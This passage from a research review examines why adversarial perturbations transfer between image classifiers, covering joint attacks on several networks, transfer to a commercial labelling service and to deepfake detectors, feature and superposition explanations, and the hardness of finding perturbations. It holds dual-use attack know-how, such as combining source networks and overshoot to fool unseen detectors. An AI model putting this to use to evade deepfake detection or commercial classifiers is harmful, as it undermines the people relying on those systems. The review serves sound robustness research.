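The nearly coinciding outlines in the plots help only untargeted perturbations. A targeted perturbation must land in the region for its chosen label, and the plotted plane may not contain that region. Out of 1,000 possible labels, ResNet-50 gave only 9 on this plane, and no network gave more than 21. A search restricted to this plane, or to a line within it, would therefore miss at least 97.9% of the possible targets.

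Near the photograph, the networks partly agree on the first wrong label. When the image was moved along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first changed their label to "orange". Farther out, even the ResNets gave different labels from one another.

Liu and colleagues also counted how often two networks gave the same wrong label to images perturbed using VGG-16. Among images that fooled both networks, the labels matched 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair. Some labels could match by chance because certain errors were common, such as "jigsaw puzzle", which made up 8% to 15% of the answers on four of the networks. But if the two networks' labels had been independent, with those frequencies, they would have matched only a few per cent of the time.

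Attacking several networks at once can make their regions for a chosen label line up. Perturbations computed jointly on four networks made a fifth network give the chosen label on 11% to 46% of photographs. Perturbations of similar size computed on a single network did so on at most 5%. In a plot for one photograph, the four attacked networks had closely matching regions for the chosen label. ResNet-101, which was not used to compute the perturbation, had a much smaller region with almost the same centre.

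The similarity extends beyond networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Liu and colleagues perturbed images to make networks give a chosen wrong label, then sent them to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know. They judged Clarifai's labels unrelated to the picture for 57% of the images perturbed using VGG-16 and 76% of those perturbed using several networks together. Clarifai gave a label close to the chosen one for only 2% and 18%, respectively.

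### Do perturbations from complex models transfer better?

The support vector machine was an exception in Tramèr and colleagues' distance measurements. When it was the source, its boundary was much farther from the other classifiers' boundaries along adversarial directions. Charles and colleagues also found weak transfer from support vector machines in the MNIST experiment described earlier. Perturbations from 50 linear support vector machines fooled 50 neural networks barely more often than random noise did. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because they perturbed 1,000 test images per model at each of 40 limits.

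Charles and colleagues suggest that perturbations from more complex models are more likely to transfer, but their data support this only when the target is a network. For both kinds of target, perturbations transferred best from a model of the same kind as the target.

By contrast, Demontis and colleagues found that simpler sources transfer better. Their linear support vector machine was a very good source when strongly regularised but a very poor one when weakly regularised. If Charles and colleagues' support vector machines were weakly regularised, their poor transfer would be unsurprising.

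The number of classes may also matter. A linear support vector machine usually handles ten digits with ten separate classifiers, each trained to tell one digit from the rest. Tramèr and colleagues think this setup explains their exception, because it changes the problem the attacker solves. Logistic regression also has flat boundaries but was not an exception, so flatness alone can't be the cause. The software that Charles and colleagues used trains one classifier per digit by default, so their result may have the same explanation. Demontis and colleagues avoided the issue by using only two digits.

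Charles and colleagues changed the model's complexity, type and training method all at once, so comparing weak and strong regularisation within one kind of model is more informative than comparing different kinds. That comparison suggests that perturbations transfer better when they are made on simpler models.

### Training the same network twice

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared decision regions without attacking anything. They picked three random CIFAR-10 images, took the plane through them, and recorded the labels that two networks gave to 2,500 points on it. Their score is the share of points on which the networks agree, averaged over 500 such planes. For pairs that differed only in the training run, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the results were as follows:

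| Design | Agreement between runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Small vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Convolutional networks of different designs also had similar decision regions, while the transformer and MLP-Mixer (a network built from fully connected layers applied to patches of the image) differed from them and from each other. Those two were much less accurate, so poor training might partly explain the low agreement.

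Wider convolutional networks agreed more. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation also increased agreement, to 87.2% for ResNet-18. Consistent with this, Crawford and colleagues found that the same method made perturbations specific to one network much rarer.

But agreement on these planes is weak evidence about adversarial perturbations. If two images are 15 apart, a square grid of 2,500 points has a spacing of about 0.37, which is larger than the 0.25 step that fooled Paiton and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every image. Two networks could agree almost everywhere on such a grid and still have boundaries too far apart for a short perturbation to cross both. The planes also run between ordinary images, whereas an attacker looks for the direction of the closest boundary.

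Nakkiran's experiment with mislabelled images left open whether two networks would be fragile in different directions. Other measurements by Somepalli and colleagues bear on this question. They gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels and varied the width of a ResNet-18. At the width where the network could only just fit the training set, its regions broke into many small fragments that differed between training runs, and the mislabelled images lay very close to the boundary. At the standard width, about six times as large, the regions were smoother and the runs agreed much more. So fitting wrong labels can produce boundaries peculiar to one network, but a network with plenty of spare capacity may avoid most of them.

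### The same mistake or a different one

Two networks can both misclassify a perturbed image but give it different wrong labels. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) separates three possible outcomes. If a perturbation makes the source network label a cat as a dog, the target network can still label it correctly, make the same mistake, or make a different one, such as "frog".

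They trained three networks of each design on three collections of small images. Two of the three networks started from the same initial weights and differed only in the randomness of training, such as the order of the images. The researchers also used copies of the source network, saved earlier in its training, as targets. The main transfer comparisons used 2,000 images that all the networks classified correctly.

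Most of the perturbations that fooled a target caused the same mistake. Across targets, the rate of same mistakes rose with the overall transfer rate (correlation above 0.99) and fell as the gap between the boundaries grew (correlation below −0.90). The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because Waseda and colleagues measured the gap along the source's gradient, which is also the direction of their one-step attack.

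Different mistakes never disappeared. On STL-10, whose photographs are larger than those in CIFAR-10, about 20% of one-step targeted perturbations caused a different mistake even when the two networks shared their design and their initial weights. Longer steps caused more same mistakes, but the rate of different mistakes stayed level or also rose. A longer step moves the input out of the target network's correct region but doesn't ensure that it lands in the same wrong one.

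Attacks that minimize the length of the perturbation hardly transferred. On CIFAR-10, they failed even on a copy of the source network saved at epoch 80 of 100. The last 20 epochs had moved the boundary only a little, but farther than these perturbations went past it. This is probably the clearest demonstration that transfer depends on overshoot, since two separately trained networks are unlikely to be as similar as the source network and its epoch-80 copy.

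Waseda and colleagues use non-robust features to explain why two networks make different mistakes on the same perturbed image. A perturbation might contain one pattern typical of dogs and another typical of frogs, and the networks could weight them differently. To test this, they computed perturbations that made one network give one random label and a second network give another. This worked for more than 90% of images on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, labelled with either the first network's wrong answers or the second's, and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

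When the attacked networks were two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights, the new networks scored 50% to 59% on CIFAR-10, whichever set of labels they were trained on. Guessing would score 10%, so the perturbations contained useful patterns for both wrong classes. The evidence was mixed when the attacked networks were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, because one of the four new networks scored 10.2%, no better than guessing.

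The experiment shows that one perturbation can be designed to hold two patterns. It doesn't show that ordinary perturbations cause different mistakes in this way, and Waseda and colleagues allow for other causes. A boundary between "dog" and "frog" that sits in a slightly different place in each network would also cause different mistakes.

They also report fewer different mistakes when the attacker uses two source networks. Adding a DenseNet-121 to a ResNet-18 reduced the number on VGG-16 from 250 to 216, out of 5,000 images. But the joint attack also fooled the ResNet-18 less often. Among perturbations that did fool it, the share causing a different mistake rose from 5.5% to 7.2%, and the share causing the same mistake rose from 9.3% to 28.0%.

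### Which pairs of networks are close

The networks compared so far differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) varied them systematically. Its 60 detectors combine six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general photographs or face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images. They form 3,540 ordered pairs of source and target.

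The researchers ran two attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and both fooled their own source model almost every time. AutoAttack is a standard combination of methods. CW-EOT searches for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise, and it pushes the image past the detector's threshold by a set margin. On average, AutoAttack transferred in 7.21% of cases and CW-EOT in 19.52%.

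To isolate each factor, the deepfake detector researchers compared pairs that shared it with pairs that didn't, while holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the increase in transfer, in percentage points:

| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of manipulated training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
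| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

How easily a transferred perturbation fools a detector depends on the combination of source, target and attack. This helps to explain why Liu and colleagues saw no clear advantage in attacking one ResNet with perturbations made on another. Their networks all had the same training images, and no two ResNets had exactly the same design.

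The attacks may differ because CW-EOT can't rely on fine details of the source's boundary, which a slight rotation would spoil. It would then depend more on patterns that the detectors learned from the data, while AutoAttack could exploit details specific to one design. The margin also adds some overshoot, which may partly explain why CW-EOT transfers more often overall. The researchers measured neither gradients nor boundaries, so this remains a guess. They also trained each combination only once, so the comparison can't show how much two copies of the same detector would differ.

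An attacker who can use enough detectors to make perturbations can often fool another detector that has little in common with them. The researchers excluded every source detector that had the target's exact design or had trained on all of the target's manipulated images. For each image, they then checked whether any perturbation from the remaining sources, made with either attack, fooled the target. On average, at least one did for 64.5% of the images.

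## What must two networks have in common for a perturbation to fool both?

A perturbation can fool two networks with different designs, weights and internal features, as long as they respond alike to the perturbed input. Separately trained networks might respond alike to inputs that neither saw in training because they learned the same fragile patterns from the data, or because they fit their features into too few dimensions in the same way. Both explanations have experimental support, but they give different reasons why a perturbation that fools one network may not fool another.

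### The same function with different internal features

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, separate what a network computes from how it computes it. Suppose network A gives the score

$$f(x) = \langle w, \phi(x)\rangle,$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the activations of the $H$ units before the last layer. Network B has the same activations after a rotation of the $H$-dimensional space, so it has $Q^\top\phi(x)$ in place of $\phi(x)$ and $Q^\top w$ in place of $w$. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their inner product, so for every input and every perturbation

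$$\langle Q^\top w,\; Q^\top\phi(x+\delta)\rangle = \langle w, \phi(x+\delta)\rangle.$$

If two networks give the same scores for every input, any input perturbation that fools one also fools the other. For example, reordering a network's hidden units, along with their weights, produces a second network with the same scores as the first.

Now suppose an attacker bypasses the input and adds a vector $r$ directly to the activations. This changes A's score by $\langle w, r\rangle$ and B's by $\langle w, Qr\rangle$. The most effective $r$ of a given length against A lies along $w$. Its effect on B, as a fraction of its effect on A, is $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If the rotation is random, this fraction is as likely to be negative as positive, and its expected size is about

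$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

which is 0.035 for $H = 512$. The chance that the effect on B is even a fifth as large as the effect on A, in either direction, is less than 1 in 13,000.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starts. They took 20 CIFAR-10 images of one class and computed a single perturbation to push all 20 towards another class, either in the pixels or in the activations of one layer. The pixel perturbations worked as well or slightly less well on the other networks compared with the ones under attack. The activation perturbations mostly failed on the other networks, although some made at the first layer carried over a little. The experiment is weak evidence about small perturbations because its pixel limits were large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest limit was 0.25, about four times the 16/255 in the benchmark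 by Wang and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models, where internal attacks carried over only between models with closely aligned representations.

Differences in internal features alone therefore can't prevent transfer. If a perturbation fools the source but not the target, the two functions must differ at the perturbed input. Two accurate networks agree on nearly all ordinary images, so most of their disagreement must lie away from the data, where training constrains them less. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and their argument doesn't explain why two separately trained networks would agree at perturbed inputs.

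### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the agreement to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y = \pm 1$, and with $f$ shifted to average zero over the data, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input:

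$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition.

An example with Gaussian data shows why a classifier would rely on a non-robust feature. Each input is a pair of independent numbers. The first averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the first number predicts the label 84% of the time, and the sign of the second predicts it 98% of the time. If an attacker can move the input by 0.2, the second number is non-robust because the attacker can reverse the sign of its average, but the first number remains robust.

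The most accurate classifier has the score $x_1 + 40x_2$ and is right 98.7% of the time. At the average input of the $+1$ class, $(1, 0.1)$, the score is 5, and a step of about 0.125, almost entirely in $x_2$, brings it to zero. Two classifiers trained on separate large samples would have nearly the same weights, so a slightly longer step would fool both at that input, even though they shared no training examples.

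To find out whether perturbations of real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on perturbed images labelled with the source network's wrong answers. Nakkiran later repeated this relabelling experiment. The source network was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The accuracies below are for ordinary test images.

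| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next label in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% or 11%. Nearly all the perturbed images look mislabelled to a person, so the new networks must have learned something useful from the perturbations. With random labels, a small part of the accuracy could come from visible patterns that the perturbation happened to strengthen, as Gabriel Goh's measurement confirmed. Those patterns can't explain the results in the last row, where the visible object always points to a wrong answer.

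Ilyas and colleagues then trained networks of five designs on the images with the next label in the list. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations after ordinary training. We would expect this if perturbations transfer between networks that learn the same non-robust features. But there were only five designs, and one that processes images much as a ResNet-50 does might both learn more from these images and be fooled more often for some other reason.

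### Does the data alone decide which patterns networks share?

Visible and fragile patterns may be less separate than these experiments suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes a classifier trained on data in which only non-robust features were useful. It still scored well above chance on test images in which only robust features were useful. The fragile patterns seem to be entangled with visible ones, so a perturbation that looks like noise may still act on something a person would recognise.

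*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* challenges the account of Ilyas and colleagues more directly. Its experiments begin with two altered versions of each image collection, one that keeps only the features an ordinary network uses and one that keeps only those an adversarially trained network uses. The researchers then trained new networks on both versions, with labels and in three ways that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. The researchers measured how much each network had learned by using a simple linear classifier on top of it.

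On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, training with labels on the non-robust version gave 65% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave. The diffusion model reached 14% and contrastive learning 7%. With the robust version, the three methods reached 88%, 86% and 78%. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods reached 31% of its usual accuracy with the non-robust version and 79% with the robust one. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

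The first non-robust features came from networks trained with labels, which could have favoured that kind of training. Repeating the extraction with networks trained in each of the other three ways produced non-robust features that didn't carry over to other methods either.

The poor transfer between ResNet-50s trained with and without labels fits this conclusion. It also shows that a shared design and shared training images aren't enough for perturbations to transfer well. Perturbations did transfer well among a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3, all trained with labels. Networks trained with labels may well share non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues suggest, but which features they share depends on the task as well as the data.

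Removing fragile patterns from the training data doesn't reliably make a network robust, so some of the fragility must come from the network or its training. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on a robust version of CIFAR-10, with such patterns removed, produced a network with 21.9% accuracy under attack at a Euclidean limit of 0.5, compared with 0% for a network trained on ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports a similar figure, 18.9%, for a stronger attack at that limit. But when a network learned from the robust version by contrastive learning, its accuracy under attack was only 0.2% at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

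### Features that have to share dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, locate the source of fragility in how a network stores its features. Superposition is the storage of more features than the network has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and the activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of the feature. A later layer that reads feature $j$ by taking the inner product with $v_j$ gets

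$$\langle v_j, h\rangle = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \langle v_i, v_j\rangle.$$

The sum, called interference, is usually small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

Stevinson and colleagues studied this in a linear network with a narrow middle layer, $h = W_e x$, and class scores $z_c = \langle w_c, h\rangle$. A perturbation $\delta$ raises the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ by

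$$\langle w_k - w_j,\; W_e\delta\rangle = \langle W_e^\top(w_k - w_j),\; \delta\rangle.$$

For a given Euclidean length, $\delta$ raises the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ the most when it points along $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$. Each input number then changes in proportion to the inner product of its column of $W_e$ with $w_k - w_j$, even if that input number has nothing to do with either class.

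In their task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. Take four classes, one number per class, and a middle layer with two dimensions. Network A gives classes 1 to 4 the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and uses the same directions to compute the scores. Classes 1 and 3 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 4, so the four scores are

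$$x_1 - x_3, \quad x_2 - x_4, \quad x_3 - x_1, \quad x_4 - x_2.$$

The input $(1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2)$ belongs to class 1, which scores 0.8 against 0.3 for class 2. The best direction towards class 2 is $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$. Changing each number by 0.13 in that direction gives $(0.87, 0.63, 0.33, 0.07)$, where class 2 scores higher, 0.56 against 0.54. Class 1 still has the most evidence, so network A is wrong. With four dimensions, the network could compare the four numbers, and then no perturbation could change its answer without also changing the correct answer.

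Network B swaps the directions of classes 3 and 4, so its scores for classes 1 and 2 are $x_1 - x_4$ and $x_2 - x_3$. The perturbation that fools A lowers $x_1$ and $x_4$ equally and raises $x_2$ and $x_3$ equally. The interference that adds up in A therefore cancels in B, leaving all of B's scores unchanged however large the perturbation is. B is just as fragile as A, but to perturbations along $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$.

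### How correlations in the data fix the arrangement

The best arrangement depends on which classes tend to have evidence at the same time. Network A does badly when classes 1 and 3 both have strong evidence, because they cancel. If neighbours in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 often occur together, A's arrangement is the only one of its kind that keeps them at right angles, apart from its rotations and reflections. If 1 often occurs with 3, and 2 with 4, B's arrangement works, as does one with 1 opposite 2 and 3 opposite 4. If the numbers are independent, all three arrangements work equally well, and the random start determines which one a network learns.

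Stevinson and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. They compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. They measured how similar two arrangements were by correlating the cosines between class directions in one network with those in the other. The similarities below are for six classes in two dimensions.

| Correlations between inputs | Similarity of arrangement | Transfer rate |
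|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Within pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Between neighbours around a cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

The perturbations that a standard attack found also matched the formula closely, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. The experiment isn't a pure test of arrangement, because changing the correlations also changes the inputs the attack starts from. Still, the 5% result for independent inputs shows that those networks shared almost none of their weaknesses, even though each was fragile and all had learned the same task from the same kind of data with more than 95% accuracy.

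Stevinson and colleagues also prove that two networks share their best attack directions if the features in one are arranged as a rotated copy of those in the other. This is consistent with internal attacks failing to transfer between Gupta and colleagues' rotated networks. Rotating both layers of the linear network leaves the product of their matrices unchanged, so the two networks compute the same function and must share every input perturbation. Input perturbations depend on the angles between features, which a rotation preserves, whereas an internal attack needs the feature directions themselves to line up. The theorem is therefore a special case of the shared-function argument. The experiment adds that separately trained functions can agree because correlations in the data can determine those angles.

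### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When an attack makes a network classify a truck as a car, it also changes the scores for other classes, such as "horse" and "ship". The researchers checked whether the angles between class directions predicted these changes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

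Separately trained transformers also learned similar angles, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. That would favour transfer, but Stevinson and colleagues don't report how often perturbations transferred between these transformers. The evidence linking angles to transfer rates therefore comes only from the small networks.

Another of their results suggests that most of the fragility lies outside the last layers, so interference there may contribute little. Widening the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of the interference and raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 57.6% to 89.1%. Accuracy under an attack with a limit of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, so a smaller share of the wider network's correct answers survived the attack. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity isn't what makes the networks fragile. They accept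 that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that an attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features, except that vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks stored. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

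Nobody can yet count the features in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time. This should be harder when there is more superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of an explanation other than lower superposition, but adversarial training changes activations in many ways, and a different change might make them easier to rebuild. They also had no way to alter superposition in a ResNet-18 directly, and none of their main experiments measured transfer between networks.

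### Why adversarially trained networks can be better sources

In the comparison by Awad and colleagues, adversarially trained networks were better sources of transferable perturbations than ordinary networks, especially against one another. This suggests that transfer does not depend only on non-robust features. If it did, adversarial training should make a network a worse source, because it discourages the network from using those features. Perturbations from ordinary networks reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained targets fairly little, to 48.1%, compared with about 59% to 69% on clean photographs.

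Awad and colleagues attribute this to what the networks have learned to recognise. They mapped which pixels most influenced a DenseNet-121's answer for a photograph of an ostrich. In the adversarially trained version, these pixels lay on the head, body and legs, while in the ordinary version they lay on patches of feather and background. Many networks need to recognise an ostrich's head, so a perturbation that disrupts that recognition should affect many of them, but one that exploits a single network's response to feather texture may not affect others. A few maps are weak evidence for a claim about 36 architectures, though some of the exceptions fit the explanation. Networks from one family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, had similar maps even without adversarial training, and perturbations transferred well between them.

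This can be reconciled with Ilyas and colleagues' account if fooling both networks depends on their using the same feature, whether or not it is robust. A feature is robust only up to some size of perturbation. Awad and colleagues trained their networks against changes of at most 2/255 and attacked them with changes of up to 16/255, which is enough to alter many features that the training had made robust.

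The same reasoning might explain Jiang and Chen's finding that adversarial training improved ResNet-50 as a source much more when the training perturbations were small. Light adversarial training could remove weaknesses peculiar to the source but keep the fragile patterns that ordinary networks share. Heavier training would remove those patterns too, so the attack would have to use features that an ordinary target relies on less. This is a guess, since neither group measured which features the perturbations changed. If adversarial training also reduces interference, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, that would remove some weaknesses peculiar to one network too.

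### How to tell the explanations apart

All of these accounts are consistent with a high transfer rate between ordinary classifiers, because in each of them similar data can produce similar weaknesses. They differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it depends on the data and the size of the allowed perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its dimensions.

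The relabelling experiment can't settle this disagreement, as the four-class example shows. Suppose someone perturbs many inputs to push network A towards randomly chosen labels, using the same multiple of the formula each time, and then relabels the inputs to match. Averaged over the inputs relabelled 2, the perturbations raise $x_2$ and lower $x_4$ by equal amounts and leave $x_1$ and $x_3$ unchanged. A new linear classifier could learn from these inputs to score class 2 by $x_2 - x_4$, which is the rule A uses and works well on ordinary inputs. Yet A's perturbation from class 1 to class 2 has no effect on network B. So a perturbation can contain a pattern that is useful for classification and still fail to transfer. Gorton and Lewis interpret the result of Ilyas and colleagues in a similar way, as evidence that attacks combine interfering parts of a network that are useful in themselves.

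A failed transfer can therefore have different causes. Nakkiran's perturbations failed on other networks, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing useful, while A's perturbation fails on B even though it contains a useful pattern. Researchers could find out which case is more common by repeating the relabelling experiment with only ordinary perturbations that fool one network but not others. If the new network did well on ordinary images, the perturbations would contain useful patterns that the other networks don't use in the same way. If it did no better than guessing, weaknesses peculiar to the source would be the more likely explanation. The perturbations would have to go well past the source's boundary, because otherwise many would fail on other networks only because the step was too short.

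Another test could use a result from the appendix to Stevinson and colleagues' paper. They took a vision transformer already trained on 14 million photographs, added a narrow layer, and trained it further on CIFAR-10, reaching close to 100% accuracy. The ten classes ended up evenly spaced, but in a different order for each random start. Because these networks share their earlier training, they probably share most of their features, but the angles between particular classes differ.

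If transfer depends mainly on shared features, perturbations should transfer well between any two of these networks. If it depends more on the angles in the last layers, perturbations should transfer much better between networks whose classes are in a similar order. Targeted perturbations would give the clearest result, because a class next to "truck" in one network may be on the far side of the circle in another. High transfer rates regardless of order would be evidence against interference in the last layers as the explanation, but not against interference in earlier layers, where the shared training may have given all the networks the same arrangement.

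## Why is there no general description of a deep network's adversarial directions?

A deep network's weights determine all of its adversarial directions, so in one sense they are a complete description. But nobody has found a simpler description that holds for deep networks in general. The theorems that guarantee one adversarial direction for many points all apply only under restrictions on the shape of the decision regions, the data or the training. Without such restrictions, the boundary can have far too many facets to list, and no known efficient method finds the nearest facet in every network.

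### Counting the facets

A ReLU network is linear inside each piece of input space, so any part of a two-class boundary within a piece is a flat facet with its own perpendicular direction. There are at most as many facets as pieces.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound on how many pieces a network can have. Take $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers with $m_1, \dots, m_L$ units, each layer having at least $d$, and let $k_i$ be $m_i/d$ rounded down. Some choice of weights then produces at least

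$$(k_1 k_2 \cdots k_{L-1})^{d} \; \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{m_L}{j}$$

pieces. The sum counts the pieces that $m_L$ flat cuts can make in $d$ dimensions, and the factor in front of it counts how many copies of that pattern the earlier layers can make. With two inputs and three layers of 8 units, the bound is $16 \times 16 \times 37 = 9{,}472$. A single layer with the same 24 units makes at most 301 pieces. No arrangement of 24 units can make more than $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, because each unit is either on or off.

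The copies come from folding the interval from 0 to 1. Two units can compute $\max(0, 2x) - \max(0, 4x - 2)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from ½ to 1. Ten such layers in sequence, with 20 units in total, divide the interval into 1,024 pieces. If the network gives the label $+1$ when its output exceeds ½, the label changes 1,024 times, and the gradient points left in half of the pieces and right in the others.

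Yet this network's adversarial directions are easy to describe. The label changes at evenly spaced points, so a step of 1/1024 to the right changes the label of every input except those at the very end of the interval. A large number of facets therefore rules out a short description only if the facets follow no simple pattern, and there is no general reason to expect a simple pattern in a trained network.

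Trained networks also have far fewer pieces than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the pieces on flat slices through MNIST images while networks trained. The count began at about half the square of the number of units and changed little over 20 passes through the data. For three layers of 20 units, that is about 1,800 pieces, whereas some weights would give over 2 million on such a slice by Montúfar and colleagues' formula. A typical unit must switch on and off repeatedly across the input space to create many pieces, which takes large or highly coordinated gradients. Hanin and Rolnick think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such gradients. They proved a bound for random weights that doesn't depend on depth, but its assumptions could fail during training, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

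Even so, nobody could list the pieces in the full input space. When a layer has no more units than inputs, its cuts normally produce every combination of units being on or off. A first layer of 500 units thus divides the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images into $2^{500}$ pieces, or about $10^{150}$. An attacker needs only the facets near a given image, but finding those is also a hard problem.

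### A perturbation that solves a logic puzzle

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that satisfies given linear conditions and produces an output that satisfies others. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

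Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". A small change to their construction turns the puzzle directly into a search for an adversarial perturbation. Give the network one input $x_j$ per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For clause $i$, let $s_i$ be the sum of its three terms, where "not $x_j$" counts as $1 - x_j$. Then define

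$$f(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - s_i) + \sum_j \big[\max(0, x_j) - \max(0,\, 2x_j - 1)\big],$$

and let the network give the label $+1$ when $f(x) > \tfrac12$ and $-1$ otherwise.

When every input is ½, each $s_i$ is 1.5, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is half the number of variables, so the label is $+1$. With an ℓ∞ budget of ½, an attacker can move each input anywhere between 0 and 1. If some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause, moving the inputs to that assignment makes both sums zero and changes the label.

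If no values satisfy every clause, no perturbation within the budget works. Each bracket in the second sum is the distance from $x_j$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and $T$ is the total of these distances. Rounding every input to its nearer value gives values that violate some clause, and for that clause $s_i$ is at most $T$ (provided its three variables are different). So $f(x)$ is at least $(1 - T) + T = 1$. A method that could always tell whether an adversarial perturbation exists would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

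For the two clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$", an attacker fails by raising all three inputs or lowering all three, but succeeds by raising one and lowering the other two. All of these moves lower $f$ at the same rate at first, so the attacker cannot tell from the local slope which to choose.

The terms $-\max(0, 2x_j - 1)$ make the puzzle hard because they have negative output weights. If all the output weights were non-negative, $f$ would be convex and linear programming could find its lowest point efficiently. The same restriction guaranteed a shared direction for one class in the convexity theorem.

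The published proof needed repair. To force inputs close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues require $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, but for small $\epsilon$ every $x$ from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. The brackets above avoid this flaw. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) filled another gap by bounding the size of the numbers needed to write down a solution. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single layer.

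Deciding whether one perturbation can fool two networks is at least as hard as deciding whether one can fool a single network, because any method that solves the two-network problem also solves the one-network problem when given two copies of the same network.

### Approximate answers and running times

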